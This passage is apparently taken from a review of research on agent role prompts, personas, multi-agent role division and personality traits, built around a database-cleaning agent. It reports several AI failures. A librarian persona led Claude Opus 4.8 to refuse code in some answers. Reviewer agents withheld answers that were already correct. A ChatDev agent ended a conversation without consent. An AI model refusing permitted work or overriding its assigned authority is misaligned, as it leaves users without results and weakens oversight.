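| Databases | 300 | 50.7 → 49.6 (48.0–51.3) | 33.7 → 33.0 (32.7–33.7) | 55.7 → 55.4 (54.3–56.7) |
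| Shopping | 200 | 58.2 → 57.9 (57.2–58.9) | 57.0 → 57.7 (56.7–58.5) | 60.6 → 62.0 (60.2–63.6) |

Outside the card game, the average persona score is never more than about four points from the baseline, and it is above the baseline almost as often as below it. In the card game, it is 11 to 14 points lower in all three models. (For two of the Qwen3 personas, the drops that the paper prints are ten points larger than its own scores imply. The table uses the scores.)

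#### Identity, prefix or luck?

Many of the differences amount to only a few tasks. Household scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests 50 tasks, the standard number. Cao and colleagues see a stereotype in GPT-4o-mini's household results, because its success rate fell to 88% of the baseline with a male persona and rose to 108% with a female one. With 50 tasks, that means it completed 26 without a persona, 23 as a man and 28 as a woman, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

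The card game is probably even less precise. In AgentBench its score is:

score = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate

The damage rate is the damage dealt as a share of the total health. If Cao and colleagues used the standard 20 games, one more loss lowers the score by 3.5 points before any change in damage. At a win rate of 60%, the win-rate part of the score then has a standard error of 7.7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 11. A fall of 26 points would happen by chance roughly once in a hundred comparisons. Testing 23 personas on three models gave 69 comparisons, so one fall of that size is not very surprising.

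In the table, 17 of the 18 card-game scores are below the baseline. All six personas lowered the score on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, and five of six did on DeepSeek-V3. Luck in the separate persona runs can't easily explain this pattern. The personas have little in common as identities, so a likely cause is something else they share.

The prefix they share may have harmed the agent whatever role it contained, because the prewritten reply sets up a chat in which the model answers questions, while the game requires a legal move in a fixed format every round. In AgentBench, an agent that fails to produce a legal move in five attempts loses the game. A prefix that made the model chattier could therefore lower the score without making the model worse at the game. Cao and colleagues don't report how many games ended this way.

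They also share the baseline. If personas made no difference, the baseline would be the highest of the seven scores one time in seven. This would happen in at least two of the three models about 5.5% of the time, so chance is a possible explanation but not the most likely one.

A neutral prefix would separate the effect of the identities from the effect of having any prefix. The researchers could keep both messages and replace the role with one that adds nothing, such as "an agent", much as Gupta and colleagues used "a human" as their control for reasoning tasks. If GPT-4o-mini then scored about 67 in the card game, the prefix itself would be causing the typical drop, whereas a score of about 78 would mean the identities were causing it. They could also repeat every condition, including the baseline, to measure how much of the difference is due to chance.

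On DeepSeek-V3, the white, Jewish and "Chinese Traditional" personas scored above the baseline in the card game, while the Christian persona scored 48.5. A prefix effect alone would not explain these differences. Either some identities affect this model's performance or the test is very noisy.

The results also don't show that small shifts grow over a long task. Liu and colleagues estimate that a household task takes about 35 turns and a card game about 30, yet the household averages hardly changed. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard can look in another, but it can't undo a bad move against an opponent, which may be why the results differ between the two environments.

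The closest evidence for the database agent is in the table, where the largest database change was 2.7 points and the averages changed by about one point or less. Calling the agent Maria probably does little harm to its SQL, but there is no sign that it helps.

### Unsuitable professions and long profiles

An identity can do more harm if it suggests that the agent is unsuited to the job. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, which involved no tools, the librarian's biography led Claude Opus 4.8 to add an in-character disclaimer to 55 of 60 answers, and 12 answers contained no code. The share of tests its code passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 wrote the code as usual, and its pass rate fell only from 97% to 95%. The two engineer biographies did not improve either model's code, but the high baselines left little room for improvement.

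A developer who changes models could therefore find that a harmless biography starts to cause refusals. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less visible risk, in which agents apply users' irrelevant personal preferences from memory to the parameters of tool calls. User preferences are only loosely comparable to an agent's own identity, but the risk is a reason to check what an agent passes to its tools as well as whether it finishes the task. Removing a persona may change very little. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), five agents without their persona file and with a shorter system prompt took up about the same range of activities over 30 hours.

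Long professional profiles can also make an agent solve fewer practical problems. Besides the written tests, Kassis gave an agent 60 bioinformatics problems, each with data files and tools to analyse them. Over three runs, the agent solved 56.7% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7). The gap varied a lot between runs. It was 11.7 points in one, 18.3 in another and zero in the third.

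The profile seems to have hurt the agent more by using up its budget than by damaging its reasoning. Software stopped each attempt at 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes. The baseline agent hit a limit in 61 of 180 attempts, and the agent with the profile did in 88. Among the attempts that finished in the first run, both agents solved about 88%, although the comparison is imperfect because the prompt affected which attempts finished. The token limit counted the whole prompt on every turn, so a typical profile would use 193,000 tokens over 40 turns, nearly a third of the budget.

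### What happens when a role limits the job

The best evidence for a functional clause comes from another librarian, a search agent. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) built the Librarian for two existing systems, HyperAgent and BOAD, in which a coordinating agent repairs software with the help of other agents. The Librarian's only job is to find code. Its role description includes the line "You are NOT an analyst, debugger, or issue interpreter" and forbids it to explain faults or propose repairs. Its tools can read files but not change them.

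To test this limit, Cho and colleagues replaced the narrow role with HyperAgent's original navigator role, which asks for all information relevant to a request. They also changed the coordinator's instructions to let it ask for analysis. The tools stayed the same, so the agent still couldn't edit files or run tests. Any difference therefore comes from the written division of labour, not from new permissions.

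A separate test changed the form of the Librarian's answer. The Librarian normally returns a short explanation and a list of files and line numbers, and software fetches the code for the coordinator. In the altered version, the Librarian copied the code into its answer.

Both tests used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the model Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the increase in output and electricity use per task.

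| Version | HyperAgent solved (%) | Extra output tokens | Extra energy (kJ) | BOAD solved (%) | Extra output tokens | Extra energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Librarian | 68 | – | – | 70 | – | – |
| Without the narrow job | 72 | 10,500 | 37.7 | 71 | 3,900 | 13.9 |
| Without references in place of code | 71 | 17,400 | 62.4 | 72 | 3,400 | 11.5 |

In the main experiment of 500 tasks, HyperAgent with the full Librarian used about 91 kJ per task and BOAD about 72 kJ. Removing the narrow job therefore raised energy use by roughly 40% in HyperAgent and 20% in BOAD. The broader role probably led the search agent to write analysis that the coordinator did not need.

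The narrow job did not make the systems more successful. Without it, one system solved four more tasks in 100 and the other solved one more. These differences are too small to distinguish from luck, since identical runs can differ by several points, but the narrow job may still reduce success slightly. In the main experiment, however, adding the full Librarian to the original systems raised HyperAgent's success rate from 69.8% to 72.0% and left BOAD's unchanged at 71.8%.

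The test can't show what one sentence about scope adds to an already clear job, because it changed the instructions of two agents at once and compared a narrow job with a deliberately broad one. It does show that wording can save money even when software already blocks the forbidden actions. Read-only tools, for example, stop a search agent from editing a file but not from writing a long diagnosis.

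### Other tests of instructions

Few other experiments test a functional clause on its own. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, changed the available tools at the same time as the instructions for using them, so a difference in results can't be attributed to either alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one such factor at a time.

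Most of the related evidence concerns context files, which developers add to a software project to tell coding agents about its conventions, commands and structure. These files resemble the functional part of a role description but contain much more background. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested them with four coding agents. The agents generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more of the project, which increased the cost and the number of steps. Their success rate did not change significantly. The paper advises developers to include only specific instructions that the agent can't get from the project itself.

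Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs on 17 tasks. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. When the agents failed, they usually chose the wrong design or connected parts of the code incorrectly, and a file describing the project did not supply the skill they lacked.

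Adding more kinds of instruction does not reliably improve results either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from a file of instructions alone. They tried all 31 combinations of five categories, such as an overview, descriptions of functions, and steps for rebuilding the library. The most useful instructions depended on the model. GPT-5.4 most often produced a library that passed every test when the file included steps. Gemma 4 never produced such a library, but it most often passed some of the tests when the file described the functions.

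Both this study and Kassis's show why software should enforce time limits. Polandra and colleagues set a five-minute limit for each library, and the agents often ignored it. Kassis instructed the agent in the prompt to keep its work under about 20 minutes, but 42 of the 360 attempts with the baseline or the profile were still running when the software stopped them at 35 minutes.

### The database agent, revised

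These results support some of the database agent's eight clauses and leave others without direct evidence.

| Clause | Evidence from agents | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Job: keep the database accurate | A narrower job cut costs in Cho and colleagues' test | Keep it, and name the work to leave alone |
| Scope: two tables | No direct test of the wording | Enforce it through the database account and mention the tables in the job |
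| Permitted tools | No test separates the wording from the tools | Connect only these tools; drop the sentence if their own descriptions explain them |
| Output format | References in place of copied text cut costs in Cho and colleagues' test | Ask for record numbers, and let software check the fields and fetch the records |
| Decision rights | None of these tests isolates them | Keep the wording, and make software hold merges and deletions |
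| Claimed expertise | Kassis's long profile lowered success; no agent test here covers a one-line claim | Delete it |
| Identity detail | No clear benefit, and a risk of refusals if it conflicts with the job | Delete it |
| Personality trait | Not part of these tests | Replace it with the check that it should encourage |

The original agent's `run_sql` tool can delete records without approval. The developer should remove the permission to delete from the agent's database account and add a tool, `propose_change`, that queues merges and deletions for a person to approve. A person should also check a sample of the corrections the agent makes itself, which could still overwrite one customer's details with another's.

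The original also lacks a rule for failed commands. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes temporary failures, where repeating the call may work, from faulty requests, which the agent has to change. After a temporary failure, five of the six open models it tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Software can repeat a failed search automatically, but it should not repeat a command that changes records without checking whether the first attempt worked.

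A line telling the agent to check the results of its changes is also worth including. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers corrupted model outputs, and the agents recovered from only 3.3 to 25.9% of the resulting malformed tool calls. Some recovered by noticing that an intended change had not happened.

With these revisions, the description could read:

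> Find duplicate, outdated and incomplete records in the *customers* and *addresses* tables. Correct spelling and formatting yourself. Use `propose_change` for every merge or deletion, and a person will decide. Before you propose a merge, list the fields that match and the fields that conflict. Read each record before and after you change it. If a command is faulty, correct it before you try again. Do not investigate how errors arose or suggest changes to the database's design. Finish with a JSON object containing *records_changed* (record numbers only), *reasons* (one sentence each) and *open_questions*.

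Nobody has tested this text as a whole, and the evidence for limiting the job and the output comes from software repair. Reading each record twice also adds tool calls, so a developer may want the second reading only for important fields.

The extra words use little energy if the server caches the prompt, storing its work on text it has already processed. Cho and colleagues estimate that Qwen3.6-27B uses about 2 millijoules for each cached token and 3,512 for each token it writes. At those rates, processing a 150-token role description 40 times takes as much energy as writing three or four tokens. A line that prevents one unnecessary sentence of output therefore saves more energy than it uses. However, a budget that counts cached tokens in full, like the one in Kassis's experiment, would still count 6,000 tokens for the description.

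## Dividing roles among several agents

A developer who splits work among several agents must settle what each one does and what it may decide. In a large experiment from November 2026, what each agent could decide mattered more than how the work was divided. Removing a team's roles did not make its first answers worse, and it made the team much better at correcting wrong ones, apparently because the team then submitted more of them for checking.

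### Software companies made of agents

A common design has a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The planner breaks the task into steps, the executor carries them out, and the reviewer criticises the result and either approves it or sends it back. The same language model often fills all three roles, with a different prompt for each.

Two well-known systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, took this idea from software companies. *MetaGPT* (2023) starts from the standard procedures of human firms, in which a product manager, for example, writes a requirements document with a fixed structure. It turns each procedure into a role for an agent. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes the five agents in an early release:

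1. Alice, the product manager, turns the request into requirements.
2. Bob, the architect, designs the file structure and the interfaces between parts of the program.
3. Eve, the project manager, writes a task list.
4. Alex, the engineer, writes the code one file at a time.
5. Edward, the quality engineer, writes tests, runs them and fixes errors, for up to five rounds.

The agents' names have no function. The agents coordinate through documents, each working from what the previous one produced. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) notes that they exchange structured messages instead of free text. A mistake in an early document carries forward. If the architect puts a file in the wrong folder, the engineer follows the design instead of the original request.

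According to *MASBench* (2026), ChatDev also splits development into analysis, design, implementation and testing. Its agents talk to each other as company officers, such as a chief executive and a chief product officer.

Early results favoured teams of agents over single agents, but better models have narrowed the gap. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reports that MetaGPT's lead over a single agent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, shrank from about 20 percentage points in the original results to 3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single agent using that model solved 90.2% of the problems, which left little room for a team to improve.

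### Why a team is hard to compare with one agent

Even if a team outperformed a single agent by a wide margin, that would not show that roles help, because a team usually makes more calls to the model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of independent attempts, and a test can recognise a correct answer. Three attempts will include at least one correct answer 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), whatever job titles the agents have. The team's lead could also arise because each agent works from its own, shorter context, or because it may have tools or information that the single agent lacks.

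An experiment on roles has to hold all of this constant. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Dylan and colleagues that fixed the number of calls and found that a planner, executor and critic did no better than a single agent. The paper's own experiment goes further by keeping the same team and changing only how it is organised.

### The same team with and without roles

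In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one model plays three agents that take turns in a fixed order. Each agent takes one turn per cycle, and a team gets at most six cycles per problem. At the end of a cycle, the third agent decides whether to submit the current answer to an evaluator, another model that has the correct solution. The evaluator replies PASS, which ends the run, or FAIL with a hint. If the third agent doesn't submit, the team starts the next cycle with no new outside information.

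In the team with roles, the Planner breaks down the problem but must not calculate or state the answer. The Executor solves it. The Reviewer may approve only a complete answer in the right form, and in the cycle after a FAIL it must send the work back.

In the role-free team, all three agents get the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Each agent must also give its best current answer and mark whether it is ready to submit. The third agent's mark determines whether the team submits. Both teams see the evaluator's verdicts and hints.

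Yang and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b on 1,600 competition mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and Llama 3.3 70B on 400. They also ran Gemma and gpt-oss on SciBench, a set of 574 college science problems.

#### The division of labour disappeared

Functional collapse happens when all three agents state their own final answer in the first cycle, so the team acts as three solvers in sequence. First-pass accuracy is the share of problems on which the team's first submitted answer is right. If a team never submits an answer, its last answer is scored instead.

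The table shows both measures on the mathematics problems, first with roles and then without.

| Model | Functional collapse (%) | First-pass accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 → 97.6 | 80.2 → 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0 → 84.6 | 71.3 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 → 87.2 | 30.8 → 31.6 |

Most of the change came from the Planner, which stated an answer in at most 18.3% of first cycles with roles and at least 88.9% without them. The Executor nearly always gave an answer either way, and the Reviewer often did. So the division of labour depended largely on the rule against the Planner giving an answer. The role-free prompt also asks every agent for an answer, which accounts for part of the collapse. But in Gemma and Llama, the numbers in the Planner's and Executor's messages also overlapped much more without roles, which means the agents were repeating each other's calculations.

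This repetition did not lower first-pass accuracy. The same model fills every role, so the Planner has no knowledge that the Executor lacks. Accuracy rose by 5 points on gpt-oss, perhaps because its answers vary between attempts and three attempts gave it more chances to answer correctly. Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

#### The role-free team corrected more mistakes

Recovery is the share of problems answered wrongly at first that are right in the end. Since a PASS ends the run, a team can't lose a correct answer, and its final accuracy follows from two numbers:

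final accuracy = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *R*

Here *F* is first-pass accuracy and *R* is recovery. For Gemma with roles on the mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.802 + 0.198 × 0.222 = 0.846, or 84.6%. Without roles, *F* was the same but *R* was 0.609, and final accuracy was 92.1%. Of the 236 problems that both teams got wrong at first, the team without roles recovered 89 that the team with roles did not, and the team with roles recovered 4 that the team without roles did not.

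Recovery was higher without roles in all five combinations of model and benchmark. It rose from 1.4% with roles to 14.7% without them for Llama, and from 25.4% to 41.9% for Gemma on science problems.

The logs point to the Reviewer. The table covers only runs in which the first answer was wrong.

| Model and problems | Submissions per run, with roles → without | Runs with roles that never submitted |
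|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 1.27 → 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 2.10 → 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.32 → 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
| Gemma, science | 1.95 → 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| gpt-oss, science | 2.68 → 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

The rule against approving right after a FAIL explains only 19% of the Gemma Reviewer's refusals on mathematics. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent told to criticise will look for faults, and it seems to find them whether or not they matter.

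### One failed problem, two teams

An invented problem shows how the rules produce this result. Suppose both teams are asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40, but both make an easy mistake. They subtract the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5, which removes the ten multiples of 10 twice and gives 30.

| Cycle | With roles | Without roles |
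|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Planner lists the steps and the Executor gets 30. The Reviewer asks for a clearer derivation and does not submit. | All three agents get 30 and the third submits it. The evaluator replies FAIL and hints that some numbers may have gone twice. |
| 2 | The Executor gets 30 again and the Reviewer approves. The evaluator replies FAIL with the same hint. | The agents read the hint, add back the ten multiples of 10 and get 40. The third submits it, and the evaluator replies PASS. |
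| 3 | The agents read the hint and the Executor gets 40. The Reviewer's instructions forbid approval in this cycle. | – |
| 4 to 6 | The Reviewer may now approve 40, but keeps asking for further checks. | – |

The team with roles has the right answer from the third cycle on but fails because it never submits it. Similarly, in the experiment, on the 998 problems that both teams first answered wrongly, 20 runs with roles ended in failure although the team's last answer was correct. Yang and colleagues treat these as a scoring fault, since the software graded the last answer submitted rather than the last one the team held. They would still be failures in a real system that acts only on submitted answers.

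### Testing whether submissions made the difference

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts word for word but had software submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 mathematics problems, Gemma's recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, compared with 54.9% for the role-free team. Among the problems that both teams initially got wrong, each team recovered seven that the other did not. First-pass accuracy barely changed. This test is the strongest evidence in the paper, though it comes from one run of one model.

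They also compared the original teams at equal numbers of verdicts, by stopping each role-free run once it had received as many as the team with roles got on that problem. Recovery was then 0.9 percentage points higher with roles (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3). This result is less conclusive than the narrow interval suggests, because in 507 of the 998 pairs the team with roles received a single verdict, so neither team had a chance to recover and the pair was bound to tie. Among the other 491 pairs, the difference was 1.8 points (−2.9 to +6.5), so roles could still help or hinder a team's use of each verdict by a few points.

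A test of roles can mislead if removing the role prompt also removes information the agents need. In this experiment, feedback normally reaches each agent through a slot in its role prompt, so deleting the prompt deletes the feedback too. When Yang and colleagues ran another version with neither roles nor feedback, Gemma's recovery fell to 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. In 84.5% of its failed runs, the team without roles repeated a single answer throughout. A researcher who didn't notice the missing feedback would have concluded that roles help agents recover.

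#### Where the result may not apply

The evaluator has the correct answer, so an extra submission can only help. Most real checks are weaker. If software tests wrongly pass 5% of faulty programs, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one of four faulty submissions will pass. With such checks, a reviewer that holds back weak answers would be more useful than it was here.

Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science problems, with one model playing all the agents. A team that combines different models might gain more from dividing the work. After their planned experiment, the researchers added both the role-free team with feedback and the forced submissions, which they call exploratory. A second run of the main Gemma comparison gave nearly the same result on mathematics. On science, the advantage was similar in size but no longer quite statistically significant.

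The experiment also does not show that using a team was worthwhile. In an earlier set of runs with the same limit on calls, a single Gemma agent solved 86.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% for the team with roles. The single agent also made fewer than half as many calls. A single gpt-oss agent solved 79.0% and the team solved 80.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The role-free Gemma team with feedback beat the single agent, but the two ran at different times and used the evaluator differently.

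### Enforcing roles through the message format

The Planner can disobey a prompt that tells it not to answer. Yang and colleagues also built a version in which the message format prevents it from answering. The Planner writes its plan as a JSON object that has no field for an answer. The Executor receives this plan and the problem, but not the shared history. The Reviewer can accept or criticise the Executor's answer, but can't write its own. If a message breaks the format, the software requests a new one, and after too many failures the run ends.

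The Planners stopped giving answers. Recovery also rose, probably because Reviewers approved more often in this format. For the mathematics problems, the table compares the enforced roles with the same roles in ordinary prompts. The last two columns give the change in final accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Recovery, prompt → format (%) | Runs that never finished (%) | Unfinished runs count as wrong | Unfinished runs left out |
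|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.2 → 31.4 | 8.0 | −2.25 | +1.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.4 → 39.5 | 9.9 | −0.50 | +3.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 → 13.9 | 17.0 | +1.75 | +4.53 |

Only Llama's gain in recovery was statistically significant. When unfinished runs are counted as wrong, as Yang and colleagues had decided in advance, enforcement significantly lowered Gemma's accuracy and made no clear difference to the other models. Leaving out the unfinished runs makes every model look better, but it ignores the requests for which a user would get no answer.

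*MASLab* (2025) found the same problem in another multi-agent system, AgentVerse, where format errors caused between 22% and 57% of failures on three benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of these errors are avoidable. Yang and colleagues stopped an early attempt at their experiment when they found that 74% of the rejected messages had hit the length limit in the middle of the JSON. Restoring the Executor's access to the shared history also raised Gemma's accuracy by 4.5 points, mostly because more runs finished, but it had no effect on gpt-oss's accuracy.

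The format didn't always stop the Planner from doing the Executor's work, either. A Planner without an answer field can still work through the whole problem in its plan. In a sample of first cycles, a model judge found no real division of labour in 7 to 19% of them.

### Studies that credit specialisation

Several studies report that specialised agents help a great deal. They mostly removed more than the wording of a role.

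Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, built a team of agents that answers questions from public data, such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent makes the question precise, one finds a dataset, one analyses it and one writes the report, all under a coordinator. They removed one agent at a time and left the coordinator to do the missing agent's work. Over 50 questions and five models, a model used as a judge usually chose the full team's reports over those from the reduced teams. They conclude that specialisation helps even strong models.

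Removing an agent also removes its calls and its separate context, and perhaps its tools. Only the analysis agent could run code, and the paper doesn't state whether the coordinator took over that ability. Without the analysis agent or the one that finds datasets, the system often produced no meaningful report, which looks more like the effect of a missing capability than of a missing job description. The test of completeness also favoured the full team, because the judge chose the report that better covered clarification, data sources, analysis and conclusions, which are nearly the same as the four agents' jobs. On factual consistency, the full team with GPT-4o mini scored only 42% against the version without an analysis agent, where 50% would be a draw.

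*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of agents that turns descriptions of security protocols into formal models. A program called Tamarin then tries to prove that each protocol is secure. An Architect models the protocol, an Auditor writes the properties to prove, and an Arbiter reads Tamarin's verdicts and decides which agent acts next. On five protocols, merging the Architect and the Auditor lowered the average correctness score from 0.605 to 0.362. Removing the Arbiter lowered it to 0.119.

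The merged agent had to keep both jobs' histories in one context, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the roles. Without the Arbiter, a problem in one agent's work could no longer be sent back to the agent responsible. Both remaining agents could still run Tamarin, but each could revise only its own output. That fits Yang and colleagues' view that feedback has to reach an agent that can act on it. The variants had the same time limit but not the same number of calls, and with only five protocols, the paper treats the differences as merely descriptive.

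MASTA also shows that more verdicts alone are not enough to produce accurate models. OpenCode, a general coding agent running on the same language model, called Tamarin 3,728 times over the full benchmark, compared with MASTA's 1,567, yet its models were less accurate. OpenCode and MASTA are different software, so routing may not be the only reason.

Some organisations divide roles to prevent any single agent from having access to everything, rather than to improve accuracy. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent saw only its own tools, and the servers rejected any call without that agent's identity token. The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of 300 tasks. Yu and colleagues didn't test a single agent with all the tools, so their results can't show whether specialisation helps or harms.

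They do show where such teams fail. Strong models often did more than 80% of the individual agents' parts correctly, but agents forgot to delegate or left out the text or file that the next agent needed. If each of three agents in a chain is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time.

### When agents disobey their roles

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the logs of seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. One is disobeying the assigned role, as when the chief product officer agent in ChatDev ended a conversation without the chief executive agent's consent.

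Disobedience made up less than 2% of the failures Cemri and colleagues recorded. That figure probably leaves out some cases where agents quietly do each other's work, such as the 12% of first cycles in which all three gpt-oss agents gave an answer despite their roles. But even rare disobedience can hurt performance if it concerns a decision. When Cemri's team gave ChatDev's chief executive the final say, task success rose by 9.4%.

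This is consistent with the finding that Yang and colleagues' team did better when software overrode the agent with the final say, because the two decisions have opposite effects. Ending a conversation in ChatDev prevents further correction, while submitting an answer to Yang and colleagues' evaluator makes correction possible. It makes sense to restrict a decision that ends the work and to allow one that brings in new information more freely.

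### Choices for a builder

A developer who wants to split the database agent into a team should first check whether a single agent with the same number of calls does worse than the team. If the single agent does as well or better, separate permissions can still justify a team.

The developer must next decide who may submit, and should separate permission to request a check from permission to change the real data. Suppose one agent proposes merges of customer records and another reviews them. Software can test every proposed merge on a copy of the database, regardless of the reviewer's opinion, because a test takes little effort and harms nothing. A person should still approve each merge before it changes the real data. If each check takes a lot of work, such as an hour of an expert's time, a strict reviewer may be worth having. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much work a check must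 take before the work saved outweighs the corrections lost.

The result of each check should go to every agent that can act on it. In this case, the agent that proposed the merge needs a message listing which records failed and why. The reviewer needs the same message so it doesn't request a correction the test has already ruled out. After any change to the role prompts, the developer should use the log to confirm that the agents still receive these results.

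As with a single agent, the interface should enforce limits that prevent harm, such as read-only access for the reviewer. An agent that updates records may also need to be blocked from creating them, because Yu and colleagues found that agents which failed to find an existing record often created a new one. In a customer database, that adds the duplicates the agent is supposed to remove. Designers should be more cautious about enforcing message formats. A required field for record numbers is useful because the next program has to read it, but the agents' reasoning can stay in free text. If a message is malformed, the software should let the agent retry a few times and pass the case to a person if every attempt fails.

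## Adding personality traits and moods

Describing an agent as conscientious, fearful or curious changes how it writes and what it chooses, but there is little evidence that it makes the agent succeed more often. In the largest experiment on software teams, fear and high conscientiousness led agents to revise more and use more tokens, and slightly lowered their success. The one clear gain comes from a study that added a trait through training instead of the prompt.

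### From a trait to a prompt

Most of this research uses one of two systems from psychology. The Big Five rates a person on five scales: openness (curiosity and a liking for new things), conscientiousness (self-discipline and organisation), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (cooperation and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. A developer can use either system to describe a personality in a prompt, whether or not a questionnaire can measure these traits in a language model.

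The shortest method is to name the MBTI type. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) tests the prompt "Respond from an ISFP perspective" (introversion, sensing, feeling and perceiving). It also tests long descriptions that never mention MBTI. The one for ESTJ begins "You are characterized by your practical, realistic, and matter-of-fact approach" and then covers communication, leadership, problem-solving and stress.

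Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), in *Agents with Feelings?*, set conscientiousness, openness and extraversion each to high or low, because earlier research had linked these traits to programming aptitude. That gives eight combinations, and a ninth makes all three traits neutral. Pairing the nine with six moods (anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and neutral) gives 54 profiles. For each profile and each role in the team, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked three work styles, such as "attention to detail" or its opposite, "big-picture focus", and wrote a description of 120 to 180 words. For example, it described an angry planner with low conscientiousness, low openness and high extraversion as decisive and impatient, with a preference for familiar solutions.

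A personality description that includes "attention to detail" contains more than a trait. The phrase is almost an instruction about how to work, so if the agent becomes more careful, the phrase, rather than the trait, may be the cause.

### What the agent writes

Besta and colleagues had the model Qwen3-235B write stories from 100 prompts posted on an internet forum. It wrote as each of the 16 MBTI personality types and under two controls, an expert persona and no persona. Another language model scored the stories. Those written as feeling types, which are supposed to decide by empathy and values, were more emotional and personal and had happier endings than the thinking-type stories or either set of control stories.

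It is less clear whether those stories were better. Stories from most personality types scored higher for readability than the controls' stories. They were more cohesive and less repetitive than human stories, but the controls' stories were too, so personality contributed little to those differences. The human stories were the ones that forum users had voted for most, and they were less emotional and less optimistic than the model's.

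### What the agent chooses

Personality prompts also change agents' decisions. Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Agents prompted to be thinking types defected in about 90% of rounds, and those prompted to be feeling types in about 50%. Before each round, the agents exchanged messages that they were free to ignore. Across the games tested, agents prompted to be introverts did what they had announced about 54% of the time, and those prompted to be extraverts about 33%.

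These figures measure behavior, not points won, so they don't show which type played better. Besta and colleagues also chose tasks in which personality was likely to matter. They found personality made very little difference on standard benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning.

#### Acting in character without a reminder

In those games the personality prompt was a prominent part of the agent's instructions. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent still acts on a trait when the trait is one line among hundreds in its profile and the task never mentions it. In one task, an agent with a vegan's profile orders a meal, and a program checks the order for animal products. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks in four settings: questionnaires, conversations, websites and desktop applications.

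Of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash acted in character most often, in 84.7% of tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash least often, in 50.5%. On tasks about Big Five traits, scores ranged from 60.0% to 85.4%, though each model attempted at most about 90 of them.

An agent that keeps to its character in one setting may drop it in another. Huang and colleagues compared 140 scenarios that existed in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 80 to 89% of them in each setting, but only 64% in all four. Ordinary variation between runs explains some of the shortfall. When Huang and colleagues reran two other models on identical tasks, two runs received the same verdict only 74 to 92% of the time.

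The benchmark doesn't test the model without a persona, so the model might have made some of these choices anyway. It also measures fidelity to a character, which can conflict with doing the job well. One profile describes a developer who writes no comments and almost no error handling. To pass, the agent has to write a program that reads a temperature log without catching errors, even though the log may contain malformed lines.

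#### Saying one thing and doing another

An abstract description leaves the agent to work out what it implies. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave web agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or choosing a coffee shop, on copies of well-known websites. The agents acted for a user called Sarah, and the prompt gave her either a general value, such as tradition, or a concrete preference, such as for vegan products. Because the prompt described the user's character, the results apply only indirectly to an agent's own traits.

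Agents given a preference usually went straight to the matching steps. GPT-4o, for example, searched for "discount headphones" and then applied a price filter. Agents given a value first reasoned about what it meant, and they did not always act on their conclusion. Some wrote that tradition called for a family-owned or long-established café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result.

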